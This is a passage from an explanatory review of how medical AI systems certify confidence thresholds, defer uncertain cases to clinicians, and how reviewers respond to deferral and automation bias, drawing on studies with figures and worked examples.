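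*Learn-then-Test* has no such requirement. It assumes that a candidate threshold breaks the limit, and certifies the threshold only if the labeled cases make that assumption implausible. Suppose the limit is 10% and a threshold accepts 200 labeled cases. If the true error rate were 10%, there would be 12 or fewer errors 3.2% of the time and 13 or fewer 5.7% of the time. At the usual 5% standard, a threshold with 12 errors therefore passes and one with 13 fails, even though 13 errors in 200 is only 6.5%.

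Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% among them, so with 100 thresholds, each can have at most seven errors in 200 to pass. Bedi and colleagues avoid this correction by testing the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the safest, and stopping at the first failure.

Strict limits on the error rate among accepted answers require many labeled cases. Even if the model makes no mistakes on them, certifying a single threshold with 95% confidence takes at least 19 accepted labeled cases for a 15% limit, 59 for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

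All of this concerns the accepted answers, while patients are also exposed to errors in the deferred cases. Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, prove a bound on the combined error of both. In their system, a language model reads a written description of a lung nodule, settles 76.5% of cases and passes the rest to a specialized image model. To use such a bound with human reviewers, a hospital would also have to measure how often they err on deferred cases. (The nodule descriptions come from radiologists' ratings, so people had already read the scans.)

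### What medical image models could certify

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) measured how many answers Learn-then-Test would let a hospital accept. They tested nine confidence scores on five general-purpose, open-weight vision-language models. The scores included token probabilities, stated confidence and probes trained on everyday photographs. The questions came from the benchmarks SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray images), GMAI-MMBench (more than forty clinical tasks) and PATH-VQA (pathology images). They used half of each benchmark to set thresholds and the other half to test them.

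With a single threshold for all five models and a 20% error tolerance, the best score certified 11.5% of SLAKE answers, 7.1% of GMAI-MMBench answers and no PATH-VQA answers. At a 10% tolerance, no score certified any answers on any benchmark.

These pooled figures are pessimistic for a hospital that uses one model, because the five models differ widely in accuracy. The table gives each model's results on SLAKE at the 20% tolerance. The third column uses all the labels to set the threshold. The last column uses half of 1,000 labels to retrain a probe on medical questions and the other half to set the threshold.

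| Model | Accuracy | Accepted, threshold only | Accepted, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 47.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.6% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 50.7% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

With the three most accurate models, reviewers could therefore skip about half of the questions if the hospital tolerated one wrong answer in five. (The third column shows the best of four scores for each model, but a hospital would have to choose a score without seeing the test results.) The share drops sharply under stricter limits. At 10%, the highest share on SLAKE was 26.9%, for InternVL3.5-14B with a retrained probe, and at 5% no answers could be certified for any model.

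Neither ECE nor AUROC predicted how many answers a score could certify, because both average over all answers, not just the most confident ones. On GMAI-MMBench, a probe with an AUROC of 0.627 certified 2.1% of answers, while a token-probability score with an AUROC of 0.625 certified 7.1%. On SLAKE, the probe with the lowest ECE certified fewer answers than plain token probabilities did.

Labels helped most when they were used to improve the ranking as well as to set the threshold. When all 1,000 SLAKE labels were used only to set one probe's threshold, 6.8% of the pooled answers could be certified. Retraining the same probe on half of those labels and setting the threshold with the rest raised this to 37.6%. Setting the threshold alone certified at most 11.3% with any score. With fewer labels, retraining could do worse. At 500 labels, 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers could be certified with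 the original probe but only 5.1% with the retrained one, because the 250 labels left for the threshold were too few to certify it reliably. With 250 labels or fewer in total, no answers could be certified for the five models together.

Skipping the statistical test is risky. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried a shortcut, taking the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate on the labeled half was at most 20%. On the test half, the error rate exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 combinations of model, score and benchmark. With certified thresholds, it exceeded 20% in 1 of 20 combinations, where it was 20.9%. The certified method looks safer partly because it gave no threshold in many of the combinations where the shortcut gave one. With a fixed cutoff of 0.8, chosen without any labels, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 combinations and reached 72.3% of accepted answers in one of them.

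Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had the same problem with text. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted findings from 100 radiology reports, and a gate with a 10% error limit accepted or rejected each finding. The two models extracted about equally well, but Llama's confidence better distinguished correct findings from wrong ones. The gate rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's findings and only 19.6% of Llama's. Shrestha and Kim describe the limit as guaranteed, but their formula uses the observed error rate with no allowance for chance. The error rate among accepted findings exceeded the limit for both models, at 12.4% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama.

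### Filtering and flagging free text

A written answer can be partly right, and rejecting all of it discards the correct part. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to such answers. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes the claims that score below a threshold.

The threshold can be set from 99 labeled answers. Each answer contributes the score of its highest-scoring false claim, and the 90th smallest of these scores is the threshold. The filter keeps only claims that score above it. In a new answer, the highest-scoring false claim has a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold and being removed. For answers based on retrieved documents, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) states the guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − α (here 90%) that every remaining claim is true.

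An answer with no claims left also meets the guarantee, so researchers judge the filter by how many claims it keeps, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a valid filter can keep too few claims to be useful. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) includes a test of such filtering on medical questions. In medicine, deleting claims can also make an answer harmful to a patient, even if everything left is true. For example, the filter might keep "give 500 mg" but remove the less certain "halve the dose in kidney disease".

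Bedi and colleagues flag doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them. They had Llama-3.3-70B summarize documents in five collections, four of them clinical. GPT-5 labeled the errors, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini scored each sentence. They set a limit of 15% on the share of summaries containing an unflagged invented statement. In repeated tests, that share averaged between 5.7% and 12.8%, and the system flagged 8–24% of summary sentences. Deferring whole summaries under the same limit would have sent 28–84% of them to review, including many with no invented statements.

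Omissions were harder to catch. To limit the average share of missed omissions to 15%, the system had to show reviewers about a quarter of the sentences in short radiology reports. For longer documents it had to show 62–72%, so a reviewer might as well read the original.

The study also shows the risk of adding rules to a certified system. The system showed a sentence only if it looked both important and missing from the summary. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the rule for importance and then added the rule for missing content, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. The same problem arises when a gate's threshold is certified but a second, untested rule lets it accept more cases.

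Comparable tests on legal text seem to be missing.

### What breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when the patients change, as they can at a new hospital. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five conventional classifiers, not language models, to detect chronic kidney disease in records from a hospital in India. Prediction sets built to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so for 80–98% of other patients from that hospital, but for only 21–25% of 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

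Four of the five models still produced single-answer sets for 80–100% of the Boston patients, so a gate based on set size would have accepted most of these errors. One model gave a single answer for every patient and was right for 23.7%, exactly the share who had the disease, as would happen if it called everyone diseased. The test was deliberately harsh because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 measurements, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from the Indian data.

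A guarantee on accepted answers applies only to the model and confidence score used to calibrate it, so it no longer holds once the developer updates the model, even if the patient population stays the same.

Ten questions about one patient's scan carry less information than ten questions about different patients, because the cases are correlated. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' pooled analysis, all five models answered each question. For one probe, counting every answer as an independent case certified 26.9% of SLAKE answers, compared with 6.0% when each question counted once. The looser threshold led to an average error rate of 20.9% on the test questions, above the 20% limit. SLAKE also has nearly 12 questions per image. When each image counted as one case, none of the original scores could certify any answers, although a retrained probe certified 30.6%. A hospital that labels several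 notes per patient would similarly have to count each patient as one case.

The guarantee covers errors as the labels define them, and the labels can be wrong. For generated X-ray reports, conformal methods have relied on software that extracts findings from each report and compares them with those in a radiologist's original. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), for example, scores reports this way. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged 970 generated reports on 97 X-ray studies against the images. CheXbert, a widely used labeler, showed no positive correlation with their judgments (−0.13, with an uncertainty range that includes zero). Part of the problem was the reference reports, since the radiologists found 30 of the 97 clinically unacceptable.

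Kontogeorgis and colleagues then used CheXbert's labels to build sets of candidate reports that should include an acceptable one 70% of the time. By the radiologists' standard, one method's sets did so 67–68% of the time, with about five reports per set. Another method reached 75–76%, but its sets kept nearly all ten candidates. The first method's shortfall is small for labels this poor, and it was measured on a single split of the data. GREEN, an error measure that counts clinically significant mistakes, agreed with the radiologists much better than CheXbert did, with a correlation of 0.70.

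Label errors do the most damage when the score makes the same errors. Bedi and colleagues tested this by corrupting their labels. In one collection, the 15% limit held even when the labels missed a random fifth of the invented statements. When the labels missed the same statements as the scoring model, the share of summaries with an unflagged invented statement rose to 16–17% in two collections and 27% in a third. Many projects save money by using related models to label and to score, which makes such shared errors more likely.

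An average guarantee can hold even when one group of patients does badly, which *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) identifies as a serious problem for high-stakes decisions. In Shrestha and Kim's second test, on US drug labels, only 2.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions were wrong, so a single 5% error limit accepted all of them. But about a quarter of the extractions from the sections on use in children were wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each section rejected all the pediatric extractions. Separate thresholds are a sound fix, but each group needs enough labeled cases of its own.

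### Recalibration, weighting and online methods

The most dependable response to all these changes is to label new cases and recompute the threshold. Bedi and colleagues found that thresholds were less reliable when carried over from one document type to another, and they advise recalibrating in each new setting. Recalibration restores the guarantee but doesn't ensure that the gate is useful. In Boston, Eniolade's classifiers ranked patients little better than chance, so a correct threshold would have sent nearly everyone to a human. Recalibration also comes late, because the system keeps accepting cases under the old threshold until someone has noticed the change and collected new labels.

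Weighting is a way to reuse the old labels by giving more influence to cases that resemble the new ones. In Eniolade's data, 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of the Boston patients had kidney disease. To imitate Boston, each diseased patient among the labeled cases would count as 0.237 ÷ 0.625 = 0.38 of a case, and each healthy one as 0.763 ÷ 0.375 = 2.03. This is valid only if the model's input data have the same distribution in both places among diseased patients, and likewise among healthy ones. The seven missing measurements violate this condition. Weighting would also make Eniolade's 60 labeled cases for building the sets only as informative as about 37 unweighted ones.

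Online methods adjust the error allowance after each case. One common rule is

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step. With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss, whatever happens to the patients. But the guarantee concerns the long-run average, so a bad month can be followed by an overcautious one and still count as success. The rule also needs to know the right answers, so to use it on accepted cases, a hospital would have to keep auditing a random sample of them.

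Researchers have begun to adapt these ideas to language models in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026). *SHIFT-JEV* combines certified abstention with continual adaptation.

### Trials in which people saw prediction sets

When the software defers a case, it can give the reviewer the set of answers it could not choose between. Most of the evidence on whether this helps comes from members of the public doing everyday tasks.

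Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Participants got no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set. The conformal sets contained the right answer about as often as the top three did, but were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers. In all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw the top three, but not consistently faster. On the comments, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who saw the top three.

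Two details make this less encouraging for deferral. In two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help. On the comments it got 67.2% right. And the conformal sets helped most when they held a single answer, which are the cases a gate would have accepted without asking anyone. (The second finding comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.)

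Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, came closer to the conditions of a deferred case. They had 600 people label images from 1,000 categories, some of them heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten or a conformal set. On easy distorted images, people with conformal sets got 79.5% right, compared with 89.6% for those who saw only the top answer. On hard distorted images, the sets did better than the other displays:

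| Hard distorted images | No prediction | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (about 30 answers) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets (about 91 answers) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

With the larger sets, people did about as well as those with no prediction, and people shown the other two displays did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases. Sets of 91 answers are unlikely in a clinic that is choosing among a few drugs, but the sets are still largest where people most need help. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a study of image classifiers, found that the sets reliably contained the true class of abnormality but often added classes that experts considered unlikely.

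*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best use of a prediction set is not well defined. A set of two drugs doesn't show a reviewer whether the odds are even or nine to one, and the reviewer's decision may depend on that.

The one trial here with clinicians tested flags on summaries, not sets of answers. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's flags, and looked for important information that the summary had left out. Without flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, the clinicians and the system together found 79.0% in the same amount of time, but that total counts every omission the system flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They corrected invented statements at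 similar rates whether or not the system had flagged them.

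## How people decide the cases a model defers

Researchers usually test a deferral rule by simulation. They separately collect a model's answers and people's answers to the same cases, then use the person's answer wherever the model's confidence is low. This assumes that knowing the model has deferred a case doesn't change how people decide it.

In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) simulated deferral with an image model, not a language model. The model and nine physicians looked for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on 414 chest X-rays. Physicians were right 80.8% of the time and the model 84.7%. Using the physicians' answers for the 20.8% of X-rays on which the model was unsure raised accuracy to 86.9%, but no physician in the study actually received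 a deferred case.

### Clinicians who learn that the model has deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption on 259 US clinicians. Their paper, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), is a revised version of *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. The cases came from 45 patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Clinicians judged each condition and decided whether to give its standard treatment. The model, which was not a language model, used chest X-rays and patient records to score each condition separately.

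Each clinician judged nine patients in an online survey, the first three without the model. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the remaining 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking at the true diagnoses, and only about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right. No real confidence score picks out errors that well, so the study measures how clinicians react to deferral under nearly ideal conditions.

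The results below cover only the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No model | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

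(The first version of the study put diagnostic accuracy slightly higher, at 66%, 56% and 64%.)

Deferral protected clinicians from the model's false alarms but not from its misses, in which the model scores a condition the patient has as unlikely. When that score was hidden, clinicians omitted needed treatments about as often as when it was shown, and significantly more often than when they had no model. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them.

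With deferral, clinicians missed more conditions than they did without a model but wrongly diagnosed fewer, so overall diagnostic accuracy was nearly the same and would not have revealed the change on its own. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, could be due to chance. The rise in omitted treatments was statistically significant, but the researchers had named diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, so the treatment result is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

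Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may read a deferral as a sign that the condition is absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it is not. Or the conditions the model shows a score for may come to mind more easily and so seem more likely. The second explanation applies only when a model answers some questions about a patient and defers on others.

Experience with decision-support tools may affect how clinicians respond to deferral. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, deferral raised the rate of omitted treatments by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study did not test the difference for significance. The difference is still a reason to try training reviewers on what a deferral means, since participants received no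 more than a short explanation.

The survey also differed from work on a ward, because the clinicians spent about 20 minutes on nine written cases and no patient depended on their answers. The cases without the model always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between unaided and deferred decisions. Neither could explain the difference between showing and withholding a wrong prediction, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those two groups at random.

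### A deferral notice that helped

An earlier experiment found that a deferral notice improved people's decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An image model had deferred on all 80 photographs. Participants saw some with no message, some with a notice that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both.

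People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with the deferral notice alone, a significant improvement. Adding the model's prediction made them less accurate on average, because they tended to follow it when it was wrong.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the notice as a sign that the photograph was hard, so they looked more carefully. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, but their decisions did not improve. Paid volunteers sorting photographs may have had more attention to spare than clinicians reading a patient's history. The notice also applied to the whole photograph, whereas clinicians saw a deferral on one condition next to scores for the others. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their result to hold for every task, and the two experiments together suggest that each system needs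 to be tested with the people who will use it.

### Adding the reviewer's mistakes to the cost rule

Chow's rule, in the simple version given earlier, assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer gets a share h of the deferred cases wrong. With C as the cost of an error, r as the cost of a review and p as the chance that the model is right, a review now costs r + hC on average. Accepting the model's answer is cheaper when

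(1 − p)C < r + hC, which is the same as p > 1 − h − r/C.

If C is 100, r is 5 and h is 0.10, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. This reverses the choice in the earlier example of 1,000 cases:

| Threshold | Errors accepted | Reviews | Reviewers' errors | Cost, perfect reviewers | Cost, h = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 42 | 300 | 30 | 5,700 | 8,700 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 600 | 60 | 3,800 | 9,800 |

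The reversal comes from the 300 cases between the two thresholds. The model gets 34 of them wrong and the reviewers would get 30 wrong, so reviewing all 300 would prevent only four errors.

The right value of h is the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases, which is usually higher than on ordinary ones. A blurred image, a missing test result or a borderline finding makes a case hard for a person as well as a model. In Farzaneh and colleagues' study, physicians were right on 80.8% of all the X-rays but only 69.8% of those where the model was unsure. Answers were judged against the majority view of other physicians, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, working without the model, diagnosed 80% of conditions correctly where the model was mostly right and 63% where it was mostly wrong. In the Serengeti experiment, people who did not see the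 model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

Using the average error rate therefore sends too many cases to people. If an error still costs 100 and a review 5, the physicians' overall error rate of 0.192 on the X-rays gives a threshold of 0.76, while their error rate of 0.302 on the uncertain ones gives 0.65. With the first threshold, the model would defer an X-ray it has a 70% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of 5 + 30.2 = 35.2, although accepting its answer would cost only 30.

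Deferral was still worthwhile for the uncertain X-rays as a group, because the model was right on only 59.6% of them. But the gain over the model alone was 2.2 points, and it depends on physicians doing as well on deferred X-rays as they did unaided. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, physicians' treatment decisions were seven points less accurate with a deferral notice, though the difference was not statistically significant. A drop of that size on the deferred X-rays would eliminate about two-thirds of the gain.

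### Learning where the person does better

Using a single value of h assumes that every case is equally hard for the reviewer. *Learning to defer* instead estimates for each case whether the person or the model is more likely to be right. Madras and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 to improve fairness as well as accuracy, according to *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put it on a firmer mathematical footing. Their model chooses among the possible answers and one extra option, "defer". Each training case includes the right answer and the answer a particular expert gave. Training minimizes

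loss = −ln q(right answer) − e × ln q(defer)

where q is the probability the model gives to an option, all the options' probabilities add up to 1, and e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The second term rewards the model for deferring on the kinds of case this expert gets right.

Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain set of findings have pneumonia and 40% have something else, and that the expert diagnoses 70% of them correctly. The loss is lowest when the model's three probabilities are in the ratio 60 : 40 : 70, which gives 0.35 for pneumonia, 0.24 for the other diagnosis and 0.41 for "defer", so the model defers. If the expert were right only half the time, "pneumonia" would have the highest probability and the model would answer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss leads to the best possible choice between answering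 and deferring.

A second reader can improve results even if it is worse overall than the first. Kondadadi and Ortega trained a small model to decide when a specialized classifier for detecting harmful drug reactions should pass a sentence to GPT-5-nano, a general language model, instead of to a person. GPT-5-nano had an F1 score of 0.765, compared with the classifier's 0.911, but passing it 7% of the sentences raised the combined score to 0.928 because it caught reactions that the classifier missed. Using a plain confidence threshold to choose the sentences reached 0.921, so learning where GPT-5-nano was strong added little in this test of 500 sentences.

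Learning to defer can also send people more cases than necessary. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to the method. For detecting fluid around the lungs on X-rays, their version deferred 36% of patients and the standard version deferred 69%, both with an F1 score of 0.96.

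### CoDoC: deferral fitted to a hospital's own readers

Hospitals often buy a diagnostic model that they cannot retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when such a model should defer to a clinician. CoDoC was built for medical images and uses no language model. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. A few hundred cases are typically enough, according to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023).

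For each possible score, CoDoC weighs the gains and losses of deferring to clinicians, and it defers where they made better decisions than the model. When the score is high enough that the model reports disease, deferring helps if clinicians correctly clear many of the healthy patients and hurts if they also clear patients who are ill. When the score is low enough that the model reports no disease, deferring helps if clinicians find disease the model missed and hurts if they raise false alarms.

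There may be few patients with the disease near any given score. One training set for breast cancer had 243 cancers among 12,169 cases. CoDoC therefore smooths the data, so that the estimate at each score also uses cases with nearby scores. Without smoothing, many thresholds can fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the system on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, with these results when it deferred to a single reader:

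| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

In tests with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule using the confidence scores could have significantly improved the results.

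All of these results come from historic data. The readers gave their opinions in ordinary screening, without being told that a model had deferred, and Dvijotham and Cemgil state that the research did not take place in real clinical settings. Learning to defer has the same limitation whenever its training data record how people decide alone. If a deferral notice changes how people decide, its estimates of h for each kind of case will be inaccurate. A clinic could correct them by refitting the rule to decisions its reviewers make after receiving deferred cases.

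### Passing on the model's reasoning

Most deferral systems send the reviewer only the case. Strong and colleagues also send the language model's reasoning, an approach they call *guided deferral*. Their model classifies reports of spinal MRI scans by whether they describe a narrowing at a given level of the spine. When its confidence is low, the reviewer sees the model's main reason for the diagnosis, its main reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

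In one example, the model's reason for the diagnosis is that the report describes a narrowed opening compressing a nerve. Its reason against is that the report never names the condition at that level. The model estimates the probability of the diagnosis at 60%. A reviewer can check these reasons against the report more easily than a score alone.

Strong and colleagues gave 20 biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. Participants first answered on their own. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its guidance and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

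The pilot can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed. A fair test would show another group only the model's answer. Specialists might also gain less, since they have less to learn from the model about reading a spinal report.

The results for guided deferral seem to conflict with the Serengeti experiment, in which seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate, but differences in design could explain this. Strong and colleagues' participants gave their own answer before seeing the model's, and they could check the model's reasons. In the Serengeti experiment, the prediction appeared with the photograph and was wrong half the time by design, so people had little to gain from it. A system that passes on the model's reasoning would be safer if it asked for the reviewer's own answer first, but neither study tested the effect of order.

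### When reviewers fall behind

Deferred cases are usually harder to get right and take longer to review. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their rule would send people about 1,000 of the 109,000 photographs collected each month, cutting the work from 302 hours to about 3. The 302 hours are based on ten seconds per photograph, their upper estimate for a difficult one. If only the deferred photographs took ten seconds and the rest took one, their estimate for an easy photograph, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours. The deferred 1% would then account for more than 8% of the work, so a clinic that plans staffing by the number of deferred cases may hire too few reviewers.

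If cases arrive faster than people can review them, a queue forms, and each new deferral delays the cases behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the cost of a review. Their best rule accepts the model's answer when

p ≥ 1 − M ÷ C

where M is the cost of reviewing one more case, including the extra waiting it causes. M depends on how many cases are already in the queue.

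Suppose a review costs 5, an error costs 100, each hour a case waits costs 1, and a reviewer finishes one case an hour. A case that joins an empty queue takes an hour to clear, so M is about 6 and the confidence threshold for deferral is 0.94. A case behind 19 others takes 20 hours, so M is about 25 and the threshold falls to 0.75. Counting the delay to later cases would lower it further. The same answer might therefore go to a specialist when the queue is empty but straight to the patient when it is long.

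This minimizes total cost, but a clinic with a strict error limit could not use it unchanged, because a certificate for a threshold of 0.94 does not cover answers accepted at 0.75. The clinic would have to let cases wait, add reviewers or stop taking cases when the queue is full.

Saketos and colleagues also consider a system that starts without labeled cases and learns from its reviewers. The system gets feedback on the model's answer only if it defers the case, and only after the case reaches the front of the queue. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple system will start accepting every answer at that level and get no further feedback that could correct an overestimate of the model's accuracy.

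The system assumes the worst accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. In a run of 50,000 cases, if reviewers have checked 20 answers at one confidence level and all were right, the system treats that level as only 52% accurate. After 200 right answers out of 200, it assumes 94%. It would need 258 right answers in a row to clear a 95% threshold. This caution takes up reviewers' time at the start, but the extra review time compared with a system that knew the true accuracies from the beginning grows much more slowly than the number of cases.

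In tests of the method with Qwen language models on math problems and medical exam questions, taking the queue of deferred questions into account made no difference when experts could answer each one before the next arrived. When the experts were slower, accounting for the queue was essential for keeping costs down.

The method assumes that experts are always right. A reviewer who gets 30% of deferred cases wrong would also give the system wrong labels, which could make it worse at choosing which of the model's answers to accept. Having a second person check a sample of the reviews would reveal the problem but would lengthen the queue.

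## Automation bias in the cases a model does not defer

A confidence gate accepts confident errors along with the right answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a threshold of 0.95 accepts 400 answers, eight of which are wrong. Some systems act on accepted answers immediately, while others require a person to approve each one. That person sees one error for every 49 right answers, all with similarly high scores.

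*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking. A deferral notice changes how clinicians decide, but it also shows them that the model's confidence was low. When the model answers without deferring, clinicians are led to believe that its confidence was high, even if the answer is wrong.

### Telling automation bias from justified trust

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine did not point it out. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, gives an example of commission in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. An error of omission might occur when a model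 recommends renewing a prescription without mentioning a new drug that interacts with it, and the physician signs without checking the rest of the medication list.

Following a model that is usually right is not necessarily a bias. Suppose the model gets eight of the 400 accepted cases wrong, and reviewers working without it would get 10%, or 40, wrong. Approving every model answer would then leave eight errors instead of 40. Checking the answers brings the total below eight only if reviewers very rarely overturn right ones. A reviewer who catches half of the model's errors but also overturns 1% of its 392 right answers removes four errors and adds about four, so the total stays at about eight.

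A high rate of agreement between people and a model, including physician agreement in the Utah pilot, is hard to interpret because it could mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking its answers. To measure automation bias, researchers need cases in which the model is known to be wrong, and ideally a group of people who decide the same cases without the model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, counts a response as automation bias whenever it matches the model's wrong suggestion. That count will be somewhat too high, because some residents would have made the same mistake alone.

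### Image readers who saw wrong suggestions

The most striking figures come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

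| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between correct and wrong suggestions, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of a correct one. But the drops are too large for that to explain them fully, unless these radiologists read mammograms very poorly unaided.

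A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readers with and without a model's output. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans, once with an image model's marks and once without. On scans where the model marked something that was not an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group seems to have had only three readers, so the result for the very experienced group could easily be luck.

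In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in their later study of deferral. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% correctly. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary image model's predictions, but fell 11.3 points below the baseline when the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

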